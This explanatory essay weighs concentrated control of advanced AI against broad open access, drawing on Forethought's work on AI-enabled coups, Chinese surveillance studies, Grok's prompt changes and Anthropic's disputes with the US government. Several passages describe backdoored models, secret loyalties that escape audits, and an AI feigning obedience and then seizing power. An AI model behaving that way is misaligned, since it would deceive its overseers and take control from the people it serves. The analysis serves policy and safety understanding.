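# Advanced AI controlled by a few or available to all: which is the greater danger, and who bears the risk

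## What is the choice between narrow control and broad access?

Companies, governments and researchers disagree about how many people should be able to use the most capable artificial intelligence (AI). Two fears drive the disagreement. Under *narrow control*, a small group can use a level of AI capability that others cannot, and might use it to coerce or rule everyone else. Under *broad access*, most people and organisations can use that capability, through a hosted service or a download, and a few of them might use it to cause mass harm, for example by making a biological weapon or breaking into the computers that run hospitals and power stations.

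Both situations already exist, at different levels of capability. On 5 December, the AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, disclosed in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the US government, restricted access to the findings and kept their methods to themselves. They judged that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. Even so, some people at the two firms and in the US government knew something about everyone's security that the public did not, and outsiders had no say in what they did with that knowledge.

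In July the Beijing company Moonshot AI had taken the other course with its model Kimi K3. Lv (2026), in *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*, reported that the company put the whole model online for developers to download, modify and run, and that the model ranked fourth in the world on one index of general capability. Kimi K3 is weaker in some dangerous fields than that rank suggests. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* mentions a British test in which it was far behind *frontier models*, the most capable AI models at a given time, at cyberattack and cyberdefence.

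A model of this kind consists largely of *weights*, or parameters: numbers that training adjusts until the model predicts text well, and that encode much of what it has learned. Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* describes two ways of offering them to the public. The developer of a *hosted model* keeps the weights on private servers, and users reach the model through an app or a programming interface, so the provider can refuse requests, watch use and close accounts. The developer of an *open-weight model* publishes the weights. Anyone can then download, run and modify the model, and nobody can recall the copies. (Open-weight is not the same as open-source, which also requires enough code and information for outsiders to study how the model came about.)

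Developers can also choose *restricted release*, giving a model, or its unfiltered version, only to approved organisations. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that in April about 50 partners received Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong cyber capabilities, and used it to find more than 10,000 serious software flaws. In June the company offered access to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, provided each met Anthropic's security requirements.

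*Compute*, the chips and processing time needed to train and run AI models, limits all of these arrangements. Three days after unveiling Kimi K3, Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers because it could not serve the demand. A free download does not remove the limit, because Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters fill 1.4 terabytes even at half a byte each, many times the memory of a home computer. Most users will therefore run it on a company's servers, though they can choose which company.

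### Building, using and withdrawing

People who call AI "concentrated" or "democratised" often conflate who builds it, who may use it, and who can direct or withdraw it. *Distinguishing ways AI can be “concentrated”*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, similarly distinguishes between developing AI, providing AI services, and controlling the tasks that AI systems perform. It described development as concentrating in a few firms while control stayed diffuse, because many users decide what to ask for.

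An AI system can be widely used even when only one company builds it. OpenAI's ChatGPT had nearly a billion weekly users by late July 2026, The Information reported, and OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* records the fastest relative growth in Africa and Asia.

Users who choose what to do with a model can still lose access to it. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two models, Fable 5 and the more capable Mythos 5, by any foreign national inside or outside the United States. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company had to switch off both models for every customer to be sure of complying. Fable 5 had by then reached hundreds of millions of people. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, and access began to return the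 next day, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Fable 5 was widely available but still under narrow control, because Anthropic could switch it off and the government could order the company to suspend access. No government could similarly withdraw the copies of Kimi K3 that people have already downloaded.

### A fair comparison

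A fair comparison of narrow control and broad access assumes the same people, with the same motives, under every arrangement and changes only who has AI. Arguments on this subject often assume instead that the few are benign and the many malicious, or the reverse, which decides the answer in advance. When everyone else also gets AI, potential victims gain a means of defence, and would-be attackers who lacked the technology acquire it.

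In a hypothetical town of 1,000 people, five would do serious harm if they could, and one person owns a powerful AI system. If the owner is among the five, the 995 peaceful people face an attacker they cannot match. Giving everyone the system equips those 995 but also arms four more attackers. If the owner is one of the 995, giving everyone the system arms all five, and the others gain a defence against attacks that none of the five could have launched before. The argument that people need AI because bad people will have it is sound if bad people already have it or will get it whatever anyone does. It is circular if they would get it through wide release.

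How useful the defence is depends on the *offence-defence balance*, which is how hard it is to attack compared with how hard it is to protect against the attack. A model that finds a flaw in a program can also help to repair it, but if a model helps someone design a virus, a town full of people with the same model would still need laboratories, factories and time to produce a vaccine. People can also be protected without having access themselves. Glasswing's partners repair software that many other organisations run, which makes those organisations safer without their using the model, though they depend on Anthropic to choose the partners well. Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers will need the most advanced cyber tools, far more than any list of approved partners has yet included.

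The comparison also needs a baseline of what people could already do without the technology. The harm the technology adds beyond that is its *marginal risk*. Anthropic objected to the June order on these grounds. It understood that the government had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards, but said that the flaws found this way were minor and that other public models could find them without a workaround. If Anthropic was right, switching Fable 5 off removed very little danger.

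The four cases in the table all assume that AI does what its holder wants. AI that escapes its holder's control is a separate danger.

| Arrangement | Who can attack with this level of AI | What potential victims have | Who can stop misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow control by the well-meaning | Nobody, as long as the holders stay well-meaning and no one steals the model | Whatever protection the holders choose to provide | The holders, and any government with power over them |
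| Narrow control by the malicious | The holders | Weaker tools than the attackers have | Nobody with equal means |
| Broad hosted access | Users who get past the safeguards, and the provider itself | The same model as other users, until the provider or a government withdraws it | The provider and governments |
| Broad open-weight access | Anyone with enough compute | The same model for good, if they have the compute | Nobody can recall the model, so defenders must deal with each attack |

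Outsiders cannot easily tell well-meaning narrow control from malicious narrow control, and a change of leadership or a theft can turn one into the other. Another objection to narrow control does not depend on the holders' motives. If *domination* means being able to interfere with others at will and without effective check, a well-meaning group with unmatched and unchecked AI already dominates everyone else, even if it never interferes.

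Real societies also fit several rows of the table at once. Anthropic and OpenAI sell hosted models to the public while testing stronger ones in private, and Kimi K3, which is a little behind both, circulates freely. A level of capability can move between rows fairly quickly. In June 2026, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models comparable to Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards against misuse.

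### Where the two fears come from

Both fears began with weapons. In October 1945, two months after the bombing of Hiroshima, the English writer George Orwell complained in *You and the Atom Bomb* that hardly anyone was discussing how difficult the new bombs were to make. He argued that, with some exceptions, ages in which the dominant weapon is expensive or hard to make tend towards despotism, while in ages when it is cheap and simple "the common people have a chance". In his view, tanks, battleships and bombing planes favoured rulers, while the musket, which almost any country could produce, had made the American and French revolutions possible. Only three or four countries seemed able to make the atomic bomb, and Orwell thought the great powers would most likely agree not to use it on one another and would instead threaten people who could not retaliate.

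He wrote that a bomb as cheap and easy to make as a bicycle or an alarm clock might have ended the centralised police state, but might well have "plunged us back into barbarism". His rule that cheap weapons favour ordinary people depends on a property of muskets that he left unstated. One musket does little, so muskets give power to whoever can gather many willing people to carry them. A cheap weapon with which one person could kill a million would give power to that person, whatever everyone else thought.

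Jay Stanley (2025), an analyst at the American Civil Liberties Union, has since applied Orwell's test to language models in *Many Are Focused on the Wrong Questions When it Comes to AI*. In 2022, the models looked to him like tanks, since only a few giant companies could build them. By 2025 he was less sure, because more firms were building them and some models had shrunk enough to do useful work on local machines. He worries about companies' power to filter what people learn, shut out customers and spy on them. He does not discuss attacks by users, which are the hard part of the analogy.

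In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Bill Joy (2000), a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, had already described technologies that are cheap but far more destructive than muskets. Nuclear weapons had required rare materials and protected information, he wrote, and biological and chemical weapons programmes had tended to need large-scale activity. Genetics, nanotechnology and robotics would require only knowledge, and their products could copy themselves. Joy called the prospect "knowledge-enabled mass destruction" and warned of "a surprising and terrible empowerment of extreme individuals". The essay also reprints a passage by Theodore Kaczynski, the terrorist known as the Unabomber, in which Joy reluctantly saw some merit. The danger there is a "tiny elite" that controls the large machine systems and no longer needs anyone's labour, which makes the mass of people superfluous.

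OpenAI's founders feared concentrated control of AI more than broad access to it. OpenAI's founding announcement (2015) now describes AI as an extension of individual human wills, to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible". The original wording was "as is possible safely", as MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) and Conn's *OpenAI Announced* (2015) show, so the founders at first made broad access conditional on safety.

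They gave their reasons in an interview with the journalist Steven Levy, which *Should AI Be Open?* (Alexander, 2015) quotes at length. Levy asked whether an open project would empower a Dr. Evil. Sam Altman answered that most humans are good and together contain the bad ones, and that many AIs would likewise stop the occasional bad actor. If a single AI were vastly stronger than everything else, he said, nothing could counteract it. Broad access creates more defenders, but Altman's argument also has to assume that they can stop an attack, or recover from one, in time.

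Alexander replied with a parable. Scientists who fear a monopoly on uranium invent a bomb that anyone can build from car parts, and they send the instructions to every household. The world is destroyed within a week. He granted that openness made most sense if AI improved slowly and stayed easy to control. But he expected a sudden leap in capability, and feared that the least careful person with a copy would be the one to trigger it. OpenAI has since retreated from its founding position. It publishes some open-weight models, as Scientific American notes, but reserves its most capable ones for controlled services.

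In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) call misuse of AI by citizens "bottom-up" and misuse by those in power "top-down". Their main point is that a remedy for one can cause the other. To prevent bioterrorism, a government might monitor everyone closely and restrict AI to a trusted minority, but this arrangement could become a totalitarian regime that AI helps keep in power. They call for a balance in both access to AI and government surveillance powers. Ideally, in their view, the most dangerous systems either do not exist or are controlled by a democratically accountable body.

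In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, sorts misuse of AI by its purpose. Under "misuse for destruction", he argues that mass killing requires both motive and ability, which people rarely have together. Someone able to release a plague today is probably a highly trained biologist with a career to lose, while the disturbed loner who might want to release one lacks the skill. AI could give the loner that skill. "Misuse for seizing power" covers governments and companies that use AI to rule. Autocrats have always needed people to carry out their orders, and people sometimes refuse. An *AI-enabled coup*, a seizure of power by a few people in which AI does work that once needed many human supporters, would not face that limit. Amodei says in an aside that seizures of power should probably worry people substantially more than destruction does, a notable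 judgement given that his own company could be one of the few.

Sorting the dangers by who causes them usually gives the same answer as sorting them by purpose, but not always. A government that starts a war with AI-designed weapons is a powerful actor causing destruction. Rebels outside the government could try to seize power using a downloaded model that broad access had made available to them.

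## How could a small group use exclusive AI to dominate everyone else?

Even a dictator needs soldiers, officials to collect taxes and workers to keep the economy going, and any of these people can refuse. In October 1973 President Richard Nixon ordered his attorney general to dismiss the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. The attorney general resigned instead, and his deputy also refused. A third official carried out the order, but the refusals caused a public crisis, and within a year Nixon was out of office.

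Refusal matters even in a military coup. Tom Davidson, a researcher at the Oxford organisation Forethought, explained why in episode 46 of AXRP (2025), drawing on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*. Soldiers do not want to fight one another and want to end up on the winning side, so each acts on what they expect the others to do. Plotters therefore capture a radio station, announce that the generals support them and occupy a few important buildings. If nobody objects, others expect the coup to succeed and begin to support it. Some plotters call the senior officers to a meeting, tell them that everyone present has already agreed, and see whether anyone objects. A tenth of an army can win this way against a majority that prefers the old government, as long as the members of that majority do not know how many they are.

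Keeping power takes wider cooperation than seizing it. Davidson mentions a coup in Ghana after which so many parts of society turned against military rule that the soldiers handed power back to a more democratic government. Coup attempts have still been common. He said on the 80,000 Hours podcast in April 2025 that there were about 400 in the second half of the twentieth century and that more than 200 succeeded, though mostly outside mature democracies. He thinks soldiers in the United States are so committed to the constitution that a plotter could not even begin to discuss a coup with them.

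AI could remove this check one group at a time. When machines can do a soldier's job, a commander no longer has to persuade soldiers to seize the buildings. Human troops are often unwilling to fire on their fellow citizens, so a new regime cannot be sure they will obey if crowds fill the streets, but robots built to follow instructions will fire. If people strike, AI and robots can do their work, and software can replace the officials who would have leaked the plan or refused to draw up lists of opponents. Unlike Orwell's muskets, an army of obedient machines favours whoever controls its instructions, and that ruler can eventually discard even the allies who helped.

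A plotter would not have to wait for full automation. A coup can succeed with a minority of forces, so Davidson thinks it might be enough for 10% of military AI systems to obey the plotter if the other 90% did nothing during the confusion. But a regime that had automated only its army would still face strikes, as past juntas did.

### Obedience, hidden loyalty and exclusive access

Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar set out the full argument in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Their argument concerns AI that surpasses the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy, persuading people and attacking computers, and that can also control robots. In April 2025 they described such AI as far beyond existing systems. They estimated that by 2030 an AI company could probably afford to run millions or billions of copies. Each copy could work all 8,760 hours of the year,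 compared with about 1,800 for an average American worker.

The report identifies three things that would make a coup more likely. The most obvious is an AI workforce with a *singular loyalty* to the head of an institution, meaning that its training leads it to follow that person's instructions and serve their interests. According to the report, such loyalty is unlikely by default, since military and government AI would attract close scrutiny. But leaders have everyday reasons to want obedient systems before they ever consider a coup. In one scenario, an AI company replaces its senior engineers with a system that follows any legal instruction, after managers reject stricter ethical rules as bad for productivity. In another, an army facing a dangerous rival hurriedly buys robots trained to follow both the law and the head of state, without settling which takes priority.

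Writing a better rule is hard because in a constitutional crisis the authorities themselves disagree about what is legal, and an AI system may know little about recent events beyond what its commander tells it. Meanwhile, governments are adopting AI quickly. Banerjee and Aarne (2026) write in *AI Integrity* that over 60% of US federal employees use AI daily and that agencies are bringing it into intelligence analysis and military operations. This figure shows how familiar the tools have become, but an official who uses AI can still refuse an order, and that check is lost only when AI replaces the official.

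A *secret loyalty* is harder to guard against because the system appears to serve its institution but advances someone else's interests when it can. Forethought thinks the most likely culprit is an executive at a leading AI company whose researchers are obedient AI systems. The executive tells them to make the next generation of models secretly loyal. Those models build their successors, and eventually one generation designs the software for military robots. The army may test the robots thoroughly before buying them, but the loyalty was introduced years earlier, and the systems that carry it have had that time to prepare for the tests.

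Researchers have built crude versions of secretly loyal AI. Anthropic trained a model to write secure code when its instructions gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when they gave 2024. Davidson called this a loose analogue, because responding to a fixed trigger is much simpler than working out when to help a master. He and his co-authors judged in 2025 that the deception possible at the time was basic and easy to discover. But according to *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (2026), researchers can already train secret loyalties into open-weight models that go undetected in black-box auditing, in which the auditor can only put questions to the model and read its answers.

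Auditors do better when they have more access to a model. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, describes an experiment in which researchers planted a hidden goal in a model and asked several teams to find it. The teams with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded, and the team that could only query the model failed. Most outside auditors can only query the model. If the people under suspicion run the company, they also decide how much access auditors get.

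The third danger is exclusive access. A few people could have far better tools for hacking, weapons research and political strategy than anyone else, even with no AI in the army or the civil service. Forethought expects capability to concentrate among companies because costs are rising, the first company to automate its research could pull ahead, and governments may merge projects for security. It also expects access to narrow inside each company, with managers withholding models from the public and then from most employees as the models become more dangerous. A chief executive or head of state may still be able to insist on full use. Davidson told 80,000 Hours that a leader who diverted 1% of a company's compute might have the equivalent of a million very capable people planning a seizure of power. The cryptographic weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI found are a small example of such an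 advantage.

These dangers reinforce one another, as the report's longest scenario illustrates. In 2030 the fictional Dr Nathan Reeves runs a single US government project to build AI more capable than any human. He replaces his researchers with AI systems that answer only to him. His AI adviser, which nobody else can use, suggests making all future systems secretly loyal to him, and no outside organisation knows enough to detect the loyalty. The army deploys these systems, and when the president escalates a foreign conflict, robots surround the White House. The story is coherent, but it requires a great deal to go wrong: nobody supervises Reeves's research, the army buys from one supplier, and no rival project is good enough to inspect his work.

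### Three routes to power

Davidson describes three routes, which a plotter could combine. In a military coup, the plotter takes control of forces the state already has. A head of state or senior general could do this through the official chain of command, a company executive through AI systems secretly loyal to them, and anyone with greatly superior cyber capabilities by hacking. Such a coup is possible only if the army has already given autonomous systems enough firepower to seize and hold a few key places. With guns and tanks, armies make the person giving orders responsible for legality. If a country extended this practice to autonomous robots, the robots would carry out illegal orders. Davidson expects competition between states to push armies to automate even if they have misgivings, because human soldiers will be slower and less precise than machines.

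The second route is a privately built military force. An AI company, or a network of firms that depend on its models, could use automated factories to make armed drones, with no workers on site to report it. Davidson guesses that as few as 10,000 drones might be enough to take the main targets and intimidate key people. This would work only if AI improved too fast for the government to prepare and robots were good enough to run whole factories. He knows of no private group that has developed a new technology and used it to seize a country. In a slower version, which seems less far-fetched, a company builds up ordinary industry for years, with public approval and perhaps military contracts, until it could switch to making weapons within months. A friendly president could make either version easier by not enforcing the law.

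Elected leaders can take a third route and dismantle the checks on their own power. This route depends least on AI, since Hugo Chávez and his successors followed it in Venezuela without any. They brought the courts under control and replaced the legislature with a new body of doubtful legality. A leader with exclusive AI could use it to plan better than the opposition and to replace obstructive officials. It is uncertain how much better the planning would be. Davidson doubts that AI will have unlimited powers of persuasion, because people rely on sources they have trusted for years. The US constitution would also slow the leader down, since an amendment needs two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states, and senators serve six-year terms. Davidson suspects that a US leader who began this way would end up taking the first route, by gaining enough power to automate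 the army carelessly and then using that army.

### Coercion short of a takeover

A group can dominate people without replacing their government. Consider a threat to shut down a hospital company's computers unless it pays $2 million, where the shutdown would cost $50 million. If the managers care only about money and believe that paying will end the matter, they should pay whenever they think the chance of the attack is above 4%, because 4% of $50 million is $2 million. In general, a target has reason to give in when

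*cost of complying < probability that the threat is real × loss if it is carried out.*

If a threat works, the attacker never has to carry it out. Better AI can raise both the likelihood of a threatened attack and the damage it would do, and one public demonstration raises that likelihood for every later target. A threat is weaker if the target can recover easily or if nobody trusts the attacker to stop after being paid.

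The same reasoning applies to force. A leader with a fully automated army could get his way without ever ordering it to fire, Davidson told 80,000 Hours, by making it clear to opponents that it would. A company would have similar leverage if others knew it could convert its factories to make weapons. Outsiders would see only a legislature passing a law or a rival withdrawing from an election, so a count of actual attacks would miss much of this power.

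A small group could use AI surveillance to identify its opponents and to find secrets for blackmail. Amodei thinks that sufficiently powerful AI could probably break into any computer system and make sense of all the electronic communications on it. A government could then list everyone who disagrees with it, including people who had never said so outright. Until now, the volume of conversation has protected people, because no state could employ enough listeners. He points out that the US constitution would probably not prevent the government from recording every conversation held in public, and that AI could transcribe and sort them all. The same material could be used for blackmail, which would require the secrets of only a few judges, legislators or editors. AI could find these secrets without a human analyst, who might refuse to take part.

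A provider can also threaten to cut off a service that others depend on. Anthropic's customers lost two models almost overnight in June 2026, although nobody was extorting them. The threat's strength depends on how much the customer would lose by switching. A company that can get a comparable model elsewhere would face a few weeks of inconvenience, but a hospital or ministry that has dismissed the staff who used to do the work would lose far more. The provider would lose revenue and customers' trust by carrying out the threat, so the threat is less credible from a business than from a government that can give the business orders.

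These kinds of coercion require much less than a coup. A blackmailer needs only better cyber capabilities than the victims have, not robots or factories. Such coercion is also easier to reverse than a coup while courts, police forces and elections still work, so it is most dangerous when it targets the people who run those institutions.

### Whom Amodei fears

Amodei ranks the actors who might use AI to seize or extend power by their access to AI, their existing political power and their record of repression. He puts the Chinese Communist Party first because China is second only to the United States in AI and already has an autocratic government with a high-tech surveillance state. Democracies that are competitive in AI are second. They have safeguards against turning their armies and intelligence services on their own citizens, but AI tools need so few operators that a government could bypass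 those safeguards. Undemocratic countries that host large datacentres rank lower. Their governments could seize the machines and run the models on them, but would not gain the ability to build better models.

Amodei lists AI companies fourth, which he calls somewhat awkward to say as the head of one. They control large datacentres, train the most capable models and know best how to use them. Some are in daily contact with tens or hundreds of millions of people, whose opinions their products could shape. But they lack a state's legitimacy and infrastructure, so much of what they would need to do to dominate others would be illegal or at least very suspicious.

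Forethought is more worried about company leaders than Amodei is, and names them alongside heads of state and military officials as the most likely to stage a coup. The two are asking somewhat different questions. Amodei asks who might impose or entrench autocracy anywhere, and a government that is already autocratic has a head start. Forethought asks who could overthrow a state from within, where the people who train the AI have an advantage that generals lack. Amodei also has a stake in his ranking, which puts the Chinese government at the top and his own industry at the bottom. His company supplies the US defence and intelligence agencies and competes with Chinese developers, though including AI companies at all runs against that interest.

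### Objections

Concentrated control of AI does not by itself amount to lasting domination. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that anyone who predicts such domination has to explain how influence turns into harm and why the available means of correction fail. The argument for an AI-enabled coup therefore rests on three premises: that AI can do the work of the people who might refuse to take part, or defeat their defences; that a few people decide what it does; and that nobody able to stop them notices and acts in time. AI progress has made the first premise steadily more plausible. Most objections concern the other two, which depend on choices that companies and governments have yet to make.

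Even a lead of six or twelve months over the AI available to politicians, journalists and other companies could come to matter enormously. This is the usual reply to the argument that rivals will catch up. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that when economies grow faster than exponentially, a small initial lead becomes proportionally larger even if they all follow the same path. To see how this could apply to AI, suppose that a system's capability equals 1 divided by the number of months left before some date, and that one company is six months ahead of another. When the follower has 24 months left, the leader has 18 and is 1.33 times as capable. When the follower has eight left, the leader has two and is four times as capable. Under exponential growth, the ratio would stay the same.

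No real technology could follow that curve to its end, but a plotter needs a large lead only for a while. Davidson estimates a 40% chance that software improvements alone would deliver three years of progress, at recent rates, in the first four months after AI takes over AI research. In that case, a company four months ahead would have an advantage like ChatGPT's over GPT-2, which came out three years earlier. Amodei wrote in January 2026 that AI was already substantially speeding up Anthropic's work, and that models might build their successors without human help within one or two years.

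The record so far favours the objection. Forethought notes that only four groups developed the costliest models between 2000 and 2020, and more than twenty have done so since. The compute needed to reach a given level of performance has been falling by a factor of three each year. Forethought still expected control of AI to become concentrated, but more than a year later Moonshot was giving away Kimi K3. Exclusive access on the scale Forethought describes depends on a burst of AI self-improvement putting one company ahead of the rest, which has not yet happened. However, a president whose robots obey him could stage a coup without such a lead, even in a country with ten equally good AI companies. A balance of power between states would not protect their citizens either. Amodei imagines several autocratic blocs, each able to repress its own people but unable to conquer the others.

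A government can easily find the datacentres and power stations that advanced AI needs, and it can disconnect a datacentre or send in the police. This makes it much harder for a company acting alone to dominate everyone else, provided the government knows that something is wrong. It may not know, because a datacentre that devotes 1% of its chips to a conspiracy looks the same from the outside as one that devotes all of them to customers. Government control of power and police is a much weaker safeguard when the head of state, who commands the police, is the plotter or the plotter's ally.

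Foreign governments might then be the only ones left to act. Davidson notes that they rarely reverse coups even in weak countries, and they would be far more cautious with a nuclear power. A country with nuclear weapons might threaten to use them against an AI-equipped invader. Amodei is not sure this would deter an attack, because AI might find ways to track nuclear submarines or attack the satellites that detect launches. This is speculation, as he more or less admits. It is harder to dismiss his other argument, that a takeover relying on surveillance and propaganda might never create a moment when a nuclear response was clearly justified.

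Employees could refuse to help or expose a plan to seize power, and most people who rise to the top of a company or a democratic government have never thought of overthrowing the state. Davidson gives both points some weight, but he pictures someone powerful who keeps looking for a little more control and learns late in the process that complete control is possible. Helpers can also be drawn in gradually. They might first keep quiet about a new capability, then write a model's rules so that it defers to a small group, supposedly for safety. Many people took part in a plainly illegal scheme at Volkswagen, where engineers and managers built software that cut their cars' emissions only during official tests. If AI replaced human researchers, a plotter might need no helpers at all.

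The AI systems might refuse instead. Davidson thinks they could even be more resistant to coups than human soldiers, because developers can shape and test them for a far wider range of situations than any recruit will face. This resistance would restore the check that automation removes, but only if the people with the most authority cannot switch it off. In 2025, according to Forethought, employees of AI companies had access to "helpful-only" models with few safeguards, and military AI systems simply followed instructions. Generals may also object to weapons that pause during battle to assess whether an action is legal.

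Davidson thinks a seizure of power probably will not happen, because power is still widely spread, and legislators, officers and employees all have reason to keep it that way while they can. But he worries that the warning signs will be ambiguous. Someone who suspects that an AI has a secret loyalty will have no proof, and others will argue against delay because a foreign rival is pressing ahead.

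**The group may lose control of its own AI.** An AI system with goals of its own might pretend to be loyal to a would-be ruler, encourage him to put it in charge of the army and then take power for itself. Davidson compares this to the Spanish conquistadors, who helped local factions against one another until they no longer needed any of them. Everyone else would have no say under either the ruler or the AI. Forethought expects that few people would attempt a coup with AI that was obviously disobedient, so the danger comes from systems that seem to obey.

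## What have governments and companies that control AI done with it so far?

The best-measured case of a government using AI against its own people is Chinese policing in the 2010s. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) asked whether local unrest leads police to buy facial recognition, and whether it then reduces unrest. They compared 9,267 protests, demands and threats reported in the news between 2014 and 2020 with about 28,000 contracts between facial-recognition firms and police or other security bodies. They tracked each prefecture, usually a city and its surrounding counties, from quarter to quarter.

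Police did buy more after unrest. When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much it usually varies), police purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. Fast-growing cities might have more protests and buy more technology, so the economists made a second estimate using only the unrest that local weather could explain. Weather affects whether people protest but gives police little other reason to buy software. The second estimate was larger, at 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

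It is harder to tell whether the purchases worked. Police buy AI where they expect trouble, so the places with the most AI could have the most protests even if it suppresses them. The economists therefore tested whether weather that favours protest had less effect where police already had more AI. Leaving out the controls, their model is

*unrest = a × AI + b × weather + c × (AI × weather).*

If AI suppresses protest, *c* should be negative. They estimated *b* at 0.92 and *c* at −0.23, so an increase of one standard deviation in AI reduced the weather's effect on protest by a quarter. Where police had bought both AI and high-resolution cameras, the effect fell by at least half. Cameras without AI did not reduce it, and neither did AI bought by bodies such as hospitals and schools. This makes it less likely that well-run local governments explain the result.

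The estimate for AI alone is rough, with a margin of error from about zero to about half. It is also impossible to tell from a count of protests whether citizens are contented or frightened. Still, this is domination in practice, because a government that its citizens could not vote out or effectively challenge in court used AI to keep them from protesting. AI added to power the state already had, and Beraja and colleagues say explicitly that they do not credit it with most of China's political stability.

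Police departments that bought the technology hired fewer officers a year later, and more of the new recruits worked at desks. This is a small, early example of AI replacing people, which could make an AI-enabled coup possible, although these departments still needed people to make arrests. The contracts paid for repression at home and also helped fund tools that other governments could buy. Firms whose first police contract followed unrest produced about ten more software products within two years, an increase of 49%, and became three times as likely to start exporting.

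### Surveillance and censorship since 2025

Governments can use facial recognition to find people in a crowd and language models to analyze what they write. In December 2025 the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank, reported that large Chinese technology companies were selling AI censorship tools to other businesses. It also reported that the Chinese state was backing language models for minority languages such as Uyghur and Tibetan, partly to monitor what their speakers say.

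OpenAI has caught some of this work in progress because the people doing it used ChatGPT. In February 2025 the company banned accounts whose users were writing sales material and fixing code for a tool that would scan Western social media for protests against the Chinese government. The tool appeared to run on an open-weight model from Meta. In October OpenAI described another user, apparently linked to a Chinese government body, who wanted help planning a system that would compare travel bookings with police records to flag Uyghurs. OpenAI could not tell whether anyone had built either system, so these cases are evidence only of attempts to acquire tools for repression.

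Iran has gone further. A United Nations fact-finding mission reported in March 2025 that the authorities were using drones and facial recognition to find women who broke the compulsory headscarf law. Police and approved members of the public could also use a phone app to report a car carrying an unveiled woman. The app sent the owner a warning, and the owner could lose the car. The app needed little or no AI, but it shows how an automated system can allow very few officials to turn reports into punishments.

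Democracies have bought similar tools, with more mixed results. In March 2025 Hungary's parliament banned Pride marches and allowed police to use facial recognition to identify people who attended them. The Budapest march went ahead in June with far more people than in any earlier year, and the police later said they would not pursue those who took part. The attempt at intimidation failed because too many people ignored the threat at once.

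In the United States, officials said in March 2025 that the State Department would use AI to search foreign students' social media accounts for support for Hamas, and to cancel visas. A federal judge ruled that September that the wider campaign to deport pro-Palestinian academics and students violated the right to free speech. The trial suggested that AI mattered less than the announcement implied, since investigators had taken many names from a website that lists activists. Immigration agents have since been using a phone app that identifies people from a photograph of their face. Illinois and Chicago, which sued the federal government in January 2026, say agents have made more than 100,000 scans with it. Being able to identify any passer-by gives agents considerable control, but the courts can still restrain how the government uses it.

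### Grok's political answers

A company that runs a popular chatbot can change what the chatbot tells all its users at once. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, runs Grok, a chatbot that answers questions publicly on Musk's social network X. Like other chatbots, Grok receives standing instructions, called a *system prompt*, before each conversation. In February 2025, users found a line in Grok's prompt telling it to ignore sources that accused Musk or President Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI executive said an employee had added the line without approval, and the company removed it.

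In May Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about unrelated subjects such as baseball. xAI said someone had changed Grok's prompt against company policy. It promised to publish its prompts, add a review step and monitor Grok around the clock.

Two months later Grok posted antisemitic remarks and praised Hitler. xAI had recently instructed it not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well supported. Outsiders could read this instruction because the company had started to publish Grok's prompts. xAI apologised and blamed a faulty update, live for 16 hours, that it said had made Grok echo extremist posts by users.

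Musk has also changed Grok's answers openly. In July 2025, Grok named misinformation as the greatest threat to Western civilisation. Musk called the answer idiotic and promised a fix by morning, and the next day Grok named low birth rates. The New York Times later put 41 political questions to successive versions of Grok and found that, by 11 July, updates had moved more than half of the answers to the right. About a third, mostly on social issues, had moved to the left, so Musk's control over the answers was far from complete.

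If xAI's explanations are true, a single employee could alter the political content of a service with millions of users; otherwise, the company's leaders did it. Either way, the change took only a few lines of text and no outside approval. These episodes show that xAI had a means of mass influence, and that in the July correction it openly tried to use it. They do not show domination, because people could ignore Grok or use another chatbot, and nobody has established that the changed answers altered anyone's vote. The worst failures were absurd enough for users to notice within hours, but a slight slant on one subject in the month before an election would be much harder to spot.

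### Anthropic and the Pentagon

xAI's users had no say in what the company did with Grok. Governments can do more than complain, and in 2026 the Pentagon tried to make Anthropic change the terms on which it supplied its Claude models.

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. According to the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a federal court ruling, Anthropic let the military use it for work such as foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. The terms always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which AI selects and attacks targets by itself. These limits were purely contractual. Anthropic could not directly see how the Pentagon used the model and had no technical way to enforce the limits. The Pentagon granted the company a top-secret clearance while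 these limits were in force.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on weapons and surveillance. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to control weapons, and that AI allowed kinds of surveillance that the law had not anticipated. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* gives the example that US agencies can buy data Americans have shared with private companies and analyse it in bulk. Limiting Claude to lawful uses would therefore still permit a great deal of surveillance.

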